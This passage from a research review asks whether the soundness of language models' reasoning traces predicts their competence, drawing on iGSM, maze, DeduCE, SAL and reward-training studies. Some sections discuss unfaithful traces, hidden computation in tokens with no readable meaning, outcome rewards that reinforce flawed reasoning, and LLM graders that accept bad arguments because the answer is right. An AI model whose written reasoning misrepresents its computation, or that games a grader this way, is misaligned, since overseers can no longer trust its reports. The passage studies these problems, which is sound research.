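The clean model was almost perfect within its training range and much worse beyond it.

| Operations | Right answers | Valid traces | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 80.2% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 42.4% | 31.6% |

Given a soundness rate of 98.8% at 15 operations, the compounding formula predicts that 98.2% of traces should be valid at 23 operations, but only 42.4% were. Errors became far more frequent once problems were longer than any in training, and neither the soundness rate nor accuracy at 15 operations predicted this.

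The last column is a share of the right answers, so almost a third of them had an invalid trace on the hardest problems. Of those 750 traces, 352 could not be parsed and 14 used or defined a name incorrectly. None failed because of arithmetic. Another seven named a quantity that was not in the problem or had some other mismatch with it, and the remaining 377 used the wrong quantity in a step. In those 377 cases, the answer survived for one of four reasons:

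- In 234, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result.
- In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, a wrong value affected the last steps, but the final answer matched anyway.
- In 4, no later step used the wrong value.

Remainders in iGSM have only 23 possible values, and zeros are common, so flawed reasoning can reach the right answer by chance more easily than in ordinary arithmetic. The 31.6% is therefore not an estimate for other kinds of problem. Still, a trace's validity was a good guide to whether its answer was right. On problems with 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones.

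Results also vary between training runs. A second run of the same recipe scored 99.1% at 15 operations, slightly better than the main run, but only 47.3% at 23, almost 11 points worse. Training for twice as long raised the share of 23-operation problems with both a right answer and a valid trace only from 39.7% to 41.3%. The reproduction falls well short of the 76.8% that Ye and colleagues reported on that measure.

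### Shuffled and swapped traces

Puduppully and colleagues then trained otherwise identical models on damaged traces. For one group, they shuffled all the tokens in the first 10 to 100% of each trace's sentences, which kept the names and numbers but made the result unreadable as an argument. For the "swapped" model, they paired each problem with a correct trace from a different problem. They trained a final model on answers alone. The table gives accuracy by number of operations.

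| Training traces | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 100% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 98.6% | 90.7% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| First 75% shuffled | 98.8% | 51.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All shuffled | 89.5% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
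| Swapped | 100% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 100% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped and no-trace models had learned almost nothing that worked on the hardest problems. The models with 75% or 100% of the sentences shuffled scored even lower, mainly because they often failed to stop writing. Swapping in traces with the right number of operations made little difference.

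None of the traces from the shuffled or swapped models passed the checker at any difficulty. These models all have a soundness rate of zero, but their accuracy at 23 operations ranges from 0 to 60%.

The experiment gives evidence both for and against a link between soundness rates and performance on harder problems. In favor of a link, the model trained on correct traces did far better on long problems than the swapped and no-trace models. All three solved every four-operation problem, so relevant steps made a difference only when a problem needed more computation than the model could do without writing anything useful down.

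The model with 10% of its sentences shuffled provides evidence against a link between soundness and accuracy. It never produced a valid trace, yet it matched the clean model's accuracy at every difficulty. Anyone comparing their soundness rates would have expected a large gap. What this implies about the shuffled model's competence is a separate question.

Part of the problem is that the soundness rate counts a whole trace as unsound if any step is unsound. The 10% model wrote a scrambled opening followed by well-formed sentences, while the swapped model wrote about the wrong problem throughout, yet both have a soundness rate of zero. The share of sound steps might have separated them, but Puduppully and colleagues do not report it. The clean model is a harder case because its traces on easier problems had almost no errors to count.

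### Is a trace without wasted steps a better sign?

Ye and colleagues found that their models computed only the quantities needed to answer each iGSM question, and interpreted this as evidence of planning. If they were right, a concise trace might be a better sign of how a model would perform on harder problems.

Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training models on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of the traces these models wrote had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. The share was 73.9% when 10% of the training traces were concise. Models therefore wrote concise traces much more often when more of their training traces were concise.

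They also kept the text of each problem but changed the question. In training, the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain, which no other quantity depended on. When the new question asked for a different quantity, the clean model sometimes computed steps needed only for the original question. In problems generated with 20 operations, the share of right answers with such extra steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant facts. Between 89 and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were steps toward the original answer.

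Most traces were still concise, so the models had not simply memorized one route. But the usual iGSM questions cannot show whether a model plans its steps for the question asked or just computes toward the end of the chain.

### Deductive consistency

*DeduCE* looks at how performance changes within a solution. Pandey, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *DeduCE*, gave models the first k steps of a correct solution and let them continue. Their measure of deductive consistency is

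DedCons(k, l) = (number of problems in which the value at step k + l + 1 is correct) / M,

where M is the number of problems and l is how far beyond the next step to look. Averaging over k shows how well a model does over more steps, whatever its starting point.

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with the numbers changed so that models could not rely on remembered solutions. On the original questions, the models were fully consistent at every distance. With new numbers, consistency fell by 15 to 30% as the distance grew from one step to five. The number of correct steps supplied at the start made much less difference, at least up to seven, the most these problems allowed.

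Pandey and colleagues interpret the decline as a basic weakness in multi-step reasoning, but compounding errors alone may explain it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its success rate would fall from 90% on one step to 59% over five, a drop of about a third. The declines they found are no steeper than that. But on iGSM, the decline beyond the training range was far steeper than compounding predicts, so estimates based on compounding can be too large or too small.

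Their results also allow a rough test of prediction. They report each model's consistency at the first step and its decay, which is how far a fitted line falls from the shortest to the longest distance. Subtracting the decay from the first-step consistency gives the approximate consistency at the longest distance. The table shows this estimate for GSM8K and for SynDeduct, a computer-generated set with longer chains.

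| Model | GSM8K, first step | GSM8K, longest | SynDeduct, first step | SynDeduct, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Math-72B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On SynDeduct, where the models differ widely at the first step, their ranking stays the same. On GSM8K the models start much closer together, and Qwen-2.5-72B drops from second place to last. Small differences here are unreliable, since Pandey and colleagues report two different decay values for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, 0.119 and 0.061. Early performance seems to predict later performance best when the models differ widely at the start.

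Deductive consistency is also not quite the same as soundness, because it measures whether a value is correct rather than whether the step that produced it was valid. The manatee trace that used the wrong quantity but reached the right total would pass.

### Soundness-Aware Level

The strongest published correlation concerns a measure that does not look at the soundness of written traces at all. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Soundness-Aware Level*, wanted to know why the same reinforcement learning turns some base models into good reasoners and not others. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They calculated a score, SAL, from each base model's internal activity:

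1. They had the model write solutions to 128,000 maths questions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, on what happened inside the model as it processed these texts. A feature might respond to square roots, for example, or to the phrase "divide both sides".
2. They counted which features occurred together and treated common combinations as rules of the form "if P, then Q". The estimated strength of a rule is (count of P and Q + β) / (count of P + 2β), where β is a small constant that prevents extreme values for rare features.
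3. DeepSeek-R1 read a short description of each feature and labeled each rule as strict, plausible or noise.
4. They plotted the distribution of rule strengths for each label and measured how different the three distributions were.

The formula for the last step is

SAL = ⅓ × [KL(ρ_strict ‖ m) + KL(ρ_plausible ‖ m) + KL(ρ_noise ‖ m)],

where each ρ is one of the distributions, m is their average, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. SAL is 0 if the model's rules have the same range of strengths whatever their label. It is higher if strict rules tend to be strong and noise rules weak. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.201 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.058.

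Wu and colleagues compared SAL with the models' average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. The curve that fitted best was

error rate = exp(−4.25 × SAL^1.09).

It implies an accuracy of about 52% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The curve explained 98.5% of the variation between models (R² = 0.985). R² was 0.87 when each model was predicted from the others.

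That result is impressive, but it comes from only seven models, four of them from the Qwen-2.5 family. SAL rises with size in that family, so it may partly reflect a model's size or training data. A simpler predictor, accuracy on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, did slightly better. It ranked all seven models correctly, while SAL swapped two neighboring models. Wu and colleagues point out that SAL needs no answer key, which is a practical advantage, but this does not show that SAL provides information that accuracy does not.

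"Soundness" here is an LLM's judgment of links between features. Even the paper's example of a strict rule only links an equivalence sign and the variable "a" to the later appearance of an algebraic equation, which is not a theorem. When one of the researchers labeled 60 rules by hand, DeepSeek-R1's labels matched on only 56.6% of them, and it was particularly poor at identifying strict rules. A model could have a high SAL and still write traces full of invalid steps, or have a low SAL and write valid ones. The SAL results therefore suggest that something measurable inside a base model predicts later performance, but they don't show whether soundness rates do.

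### What would settle the question

A decisive test would measure soundness on easy problems and accuracy on harder ones from the same generator, for many models. The analysis could then fit

hard accuracy = b₀ + b₁ × easy accuracy + b₂ × easy soundness

and see whether b₂ is clearly above zero. Including easy accuracy is essential. Stronger models are usually both more accurate and sounder, so a simple correlation between soundness and later success could reflect general ability.

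Testing whether soundness rates predict performance on harder problems requires more models than the existing studies have. With five models, as in the marble study, even a correlation of 0.85 would not reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 after controlling for accuracy on easy problems. The iGSM results show that models trained with the same recipe can also differ by about ten points on hard problems, so a study that trains small models would need to train each one several times.

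The easy problems must be hard enough to separate the models, because if every model scores 99% for both accuracy and soundness, neither score can predict which models will do better on the hard problems. The questions should also have many possible answers, so that few models get them right by luck. The soundness measure should include the share of sound steps as well as the share of fully sound traces. An independent program or a validated judge should check the traces without seeing the models' results on the hard problems.

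"Harder" also needs a precise definition, because a problem can contain more arguments without requiring a longer chain of inferences. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates problems with a controlled total number of arguments, but in 58.8% of them the longest chain is shorter than that number. Only 2.1% of the seven-argument problems need seven inferences in a row. A model might handle many short branches well and one long chain badly, and a test that combined the two would not show the difference.

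*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaleLogic, a problem generator better suited to the purpose. It sets the depth of a proof separately from the kinds of logic involved, which range from simple "if-then" rules to rules with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Each problem offers several conclusions, only one of which follows. The generator makes the others unprovable by removing or altering a single premise, so a model has to look through the proofs to find the right conclusion.

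Experiments with ScaleLogic also show why a test would have to account for training. The reinforcement learning needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of proof depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for "if-then" rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore took about twice as much training in the first case and six times as much in the second. Two models with the same soundness rate on easy problems could perform very differently on hard ones just because one had trained on deeper proofs.

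## What does a sound or unsound trace show about a model's competence?

A sound trace shows that a model wrote a correct argument once. It is good evidence of competence only if the problem is new enough that the model could not have recited the argument. An unsound trace is weaker evidence of incompetence than it looks, because some models reliably solve problems while writing traces unrelated to those problems.

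### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction in the 1960s, when he separated speakers' knowledge of their language from the sentences they produce, which include slips and false starts. Competent people still make mistakes, as when a mathematician who can subtract drops a minus sign. Correct work is also possible without competence, since a student who copies a proof may not be able to prove anything.

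Accuracy and soundness rates both measure performance, so inferring competence from them requires ruling out other ways the model could have produced the same text. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not speak for much of his life. Losing his speech made his reasoning harder for others to observe but did not impair it. Similarly, a model may have an ability that a garbled trace does not show.

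### Right answers with unsound traces

A model that gives a right answer with an unsound trace may have been lucky. It may have guessed, or two errors may have cancelled out, as the dropped negations did in the marble puzzles.

The model may also have seen the question in training and repeated the answer, improvising the working around it. Nwadike and colleagues point to a multiple-choice question that asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so a right answer shows only that the model has seen the term before.

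The error may also be a harmless slip in an otherwise good argument. In the physics study, most of the errors in traces that reached the right answer were of this kind.

Finally, the model may have done a good computation that the text does not show. *State over Tokens* (2025) separates "reasoning tokens", the symbols a model writes and then uses as input, from "reasoning text", what a reader takes those symbols to mean in English. On this account, the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass through the network to the next, and their role in that computation need not match their English meaning.

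Experiments on arithmetic support this possibility. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that deleting every token except numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. Models trained with special tokens that have no readable meaning in place of intermediate numbers did even better than usual at multiplying five-digit numbers, though they did worse on another type of problem that involved larger values. These models were still calculating, even though no annotator could have judged their traces sound.

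### Sound traces without competence

A model can recite a sound argument that it has seen before. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason to answer another question of that type, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, but both could write the same flawless trace.

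A model may reach a valid conclusion that it has not memorized through a process that does not depend on validity. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) considers the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Sam made dinner". A base model would continue with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. The paper argues that the same internal circuits produce valid conclusions when the premises happen to be arranged differently. If so, the valid conclusions are no better evidence of logical competence than the invalid ones.

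A sound trace may also be a justification that the model wrote after its answer was fixed. This undermines the claim that the trace shows how the model found the answer, but not necessarily the claim that the model can reason. Knowing that a theorem is true is not enough to prove it, so a model that writes a new and correct proof afterwards has still done something difficult. On easy problems, such a justification is weaker evidence of competence because writing it takes little skill.

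### Evidence that separates the explanations

The explanations predict different results if researchers change the problem or interfere with the trace.

| What the trace looks like | Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound, right answer | Luck | Accuracy falls to the guessing rate over many attempts or with more possible answers |
| Unsound, right answer | Recall | Accuracy falls when the numbers or wording change |
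| Unsound, right answer | Harmless slip | Correcting the error leaves a complete argument for the same answer |
| Unsound, right answer | Hidden computation | Accuracy stays high on new problems, while the traces stay unsound |
| Sound | Recitation | The argument breaks down on a reworded or renumbered problem |
| Sound | Later justification | The model gives the same answer when most of the trace is cut off |

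*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) tests models by replacing statements with logically equivalent ones. For example, "if there is a white marble, there is a gray one" is equivalent to "if there is no gray marble, there is no white one". The paper measures "logic inconsistency", the share of problems on which a model's answer changes. Models often answered equivalent versions differently, and giving them the replacement rules in the prompt helped little. A changed answer does not prove recitation, however, because the new wording may be harder to follow.

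A sound trace is stronger evidence of competence the less likely an incompetent model is to write one. Suppose a competent model writes a sound trace 90% of the time and an incompetent one 5% of the time. If the two kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, one sound trace raises the probability of competence to 95%. If the problem is in the training data and an incompetent model can recite a solution 60% of the time, the same trace raises the probability only to 60%.

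### Two views of what traces are for

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which each step and the decision to stop depend on what came before. They argue that the validity of a trace supports claims about reasoning ability more directly than any other property, including faithfulness. A problem usually has many solution paths, and accuracy does not distinguish a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. They respond to the objection that traces may be unfaithful by arguing that some tests of faithfulness are too strict, because they require a trace to mention everything that influenced the answer. An unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the trace.

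Valmeekam and colleagues argue that intermediate tokens can help a model without meaning what they seem to mean. They claim only that such tokens need not have an interpretable meaning, not that they cannot have one. Their main evidence comes from the maze models described earlier. They trained some of these models on "swapped" data, which paired each maze and its correct route with the search trace of a different maze.

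The table shows the share of new mazes that each model solved. Wilson mazes have no loops, Searchformer-style mazes have randomly placed walls, and Drunkard's Walk mazes look like caves.

| Training data | Same type of maze | Drunkard's Walk mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, routes only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
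| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped models never wrote a valid trace. They could not have succeeded by luck, because a route across a 30-by-30 grid takes many correct moves, or by recall, because the test mazes were new. This is the clearest known case of a competence that the trace does not show. But the result does not hold for every task, since swapped traces gave almost no benefit on hard iGSM problems.

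Valid traces did not guarantee that a model had learned the search algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new problems that needed traces of that length, and 87.9% of its correct routes had a valid trace. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, those figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%. They conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism.

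The maze models are small and were trained from scratch on an artificial notation, whereas a commercial model's training data includes billions of sentences with words like "therefore". Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, but they caution that its unknown training data makes those results harder to interpret.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. Nwadike and colleagues ask what would justify a claim that a model can reason, while Valmeekam and colleagues ask why traces improve accuracy. A valid trace could be the best available evidence of reasoning even if validity is not what makes traces useful to the model. They disagree on practice, with Valmeekam and colleagues considering it unnecessary to enforce meaningful traces if the goal is performance and preferring to have an independent system check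 the solutions. Their advice works for mazes, where a program can check a route, but not for open-ended questions, where the quality of an answer depends on the argument for it.

### Invalid examples in prompts

Doubts about the role of valid reasoning predate reasoning models. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that models did surprisingly well when the worked examples in their prompts contained invalid steps. Critics objected that the tasks were few and easy.

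Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because models had performed poorly on them. They gave OpenAI's Codex three worked examples per task and edited the reasoning to make it invalid, but kept the correct answers. In one edited example, "not not True" was evaluated to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. Average accuracy was highest with valid examples and only slightly lower with invalid ones, and both gave higher accuracy than examples with answers alone.

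Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in at least three of the supposedly valid prompts from earlier research. One prompt replaced −41 with −61 for no reason, then gave −61 × −3 as 123. That is the correct answer to the original problem, but −61 × −3 is 183.

These results concern the reasoning a model reads in its prompt, not the reasoning it writes. In the 2022 experiments, models shown invalid examples still wrote traces that looked much like their usual ones. The examples may therefore have prompted the models to use an ability they already had, and the format may have mattered more than the logic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested one model, now long out of date, and measured only its accuracy.

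### Do outcome rewards improve reasoning?

Outcome rewards ignore the steps, but they may still favor sound reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make this argument mathematically. They analyze GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, which samples a group of responses to a question and gives each one an advantage

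A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the outcome reward (1 or 0), and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

Let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an incorrect one does. In a large group, the average advantages are

- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for correct traces,
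- −p(α − β) / σ for incorrect traces.

If α is greater than β, the average advantage is positive for correct traces and negative for incorrect ones. With the rates from the marble puzzles (p = 0.19, α = 0.95, β = 0.38), the averages are about +0.92 and −0.22. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct traces must rise during training.

This argument relies on averages, but an incorrect trace that reaches the right answer has the same advantage as a correct one, so training also makes that trace more likely. Once most answers are right, the reward does little to keep the reasoning sound. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce bad reasoning when α is not greater than β, but the maze experiments suggest that this can happen even when α is greater. A valid maze trace always ends in a correct route, so α is 1. For the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the share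 of mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace rose from 46% to 54% by halfway through reinforcement learning, then fell to 39%. The proof concerns training questions and these were new mazes, so the result doesn't refute it, but it does show that the conclusion can't be relied on in practice.

Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute over Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Earlier work had found that base models catch up with their trained versions when K is large, which suggested that training only makes existing abilities easier to reach. But a model can also succeed by guessing when K is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge accepts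 the reasoning.

By that measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored well above its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. Many responses to easy questions still had flawed reasoning when nearly all the answers to those questions were right.

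The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it assess each trace several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand, but repeated assessments do not remove a consistent bias. If the judge tends to accept flawed traces with right answers, the true soundness rates for both models are lower than reported.

### Coherence, causal importance and sufficiency

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, also found improvement, using a weaker measure. They call a trace coherent if GPT-4o finds no false premise, misapplied rule, arithmetic mistake or formatting error in it. Coherence is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. About 85% of its solutions to problems it had newly learned to solve were coherent, and the figure reached 96% on problems that the base model had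 also solved.

The comparison with the base model is less informative than it seems, because the measure counts every wrong answer as incoherent and so automatically gives the base model 0% on the newly solved problems. GPT-4o was also a poor judge, with an accuracy of 57.8% on human-labeled responses, roughly half of which had no errors. Samineni and colleagues warn against treating better coherence as better reasoning, and their data provide little support for doing so.

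Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, instead ask whether a model uses its trace. They cut the trace off after each token and force the model to answer. If pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after k tokens and p_T its probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of reasoning is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

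where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. CIR is 0 if the answer is equally likely wherever the trace stops. If its probability is 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 after that, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

Their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is close to closure. They delete the answer from the trace and ask another model to work it out twice, once with the question and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Neither measure tests soundness, because a trace full of false steps can have high CIR if the model depends on it, and high SR if it points clearly to one answer.

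Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle-like tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. For example, the model became better at transforming matrices while its traces shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

A further experiment by Yu and colleagues explains part of this pattern. They trained the same model to answer without a trace. On tasks where the original traces had ended up with low CIR and low SR, this version was on average about 5 points more accurate than the version with traces. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the version with traces was 18 points more accurate. The model had apparently stopped using its traces on tasks that it could learn without them.

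This may also help explain why Wen and colleagues found better reasoning on AIME, whose problems are hard to solve without written working. But a model that needs to write a trace can still write an invalid one. The maze models rarely succeeded without writing a trace first, and the swapped models succeeded with irrelevant traces.

### Rewarding the steps

If outcome rewards do not reliably improve traces, developers can reward the reasoning itself. Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, which raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. They also showed the model 64 expert traces before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, this raised the final CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65, and improved accuracy too.

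In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to check the steps in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off. The judge found at least one wrong step in 194 of the 388 solutions with right answers, and 18.2% of the steps in those 388 were wrong. An outcome reward reinforces every step in solutions with right answers, including the wrong steps. It also penalizes every step in solutions with wrong answers, although half of those steps were correct. The paper's method therefore rewards individual steps.

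Their method gives each training problem a rubric, a checklist of good steps, known mistakes and optional insights. A judge matches each item to the step it concerns. Training then adds the resulting step score to the outcome advantage:

advantage of a token = outcome advantage + score of the step that contains it.

The method scores each step relative to the same-numbered step in other responses to the problem, so a step that is equally good in every response has no effect. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5% with this method, 69.0% with a single rubric score for the whole response, and 67.3% with a strong outcome-only method.

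The evidence on soundness is much thinner. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model reached the right answer without a wrong step in 14 of 30 attempts (46.7%) when trained with step rewards and 10 of 29 (34.5%) when trained with whole-response rubrics. Chance could easily produce that difference. Xie and colleagues call this share the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", although it measures soundness, not faithfulness. They emphasize that none of the 14 right answers contained a wrong step, but the same was true of the original model's four right answers. They report no corresponding figure for outcome-only training, so the experiment doesn't show how much sounder traces are with step rewards than with outcome rewards.

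### Producing and evaluating reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that write sound traces also recognize unsound ones. They took correct solutions to school and competition maths problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer, by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless solutions.

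All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at detecting damaged reasoning in solutions with correct answers. OpenAI's o1 gave less than full marks to only 25.2% of these solutions, GPT-5 to 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, to 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4% of the bad solutions.

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people on school-level problems, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions, a gap of about 6 points. The best model caught a larger share of the damaged solutions, but people's ability to solve problems more closely matched their ability to catch damaged solutions.

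One damaged solution was for a problem about 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gave the number of trucks as 20 without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues attribute such mistakes to answer confirmation bias, in which a model marks reasoning as correct because it leads to an answer the model accepts.

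They tested this explanation on four open models. While a model read a damaged solution that it had previously accepted, they replaced its internal activations for the right answer with those for an answer one higher. The written reasoning stayed the same, but the model's verdict changed in 52 to 86% of cases. The answer therefore influenced the verdict, and these models' ability to reject bad solutions partly reflected their ability to spot wrong answers.

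A model can accept a flawed solution without clearly showing a lack of competence. The models did worst on solutions with a deleted step, and people were close to chance on those as well. Several definitions of soundness allow a skipped step if the next claim still follows. Sun and colleagues told the graders to treat such gaps as flaws, so the models failed to follow instructions, but a reader could reasonably have filled in some of the gaps. The circular solutions are a fairer test of whether a model can recognize a bad argument, and most models caught those.

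Sun and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes causes the gap, but they did not compare training methods. Writing a sound argument and recognizing an unsound one are partly separate competences. A high soundness rate is evidence only of the first, so it does not show that the model can judge other models' traces well.
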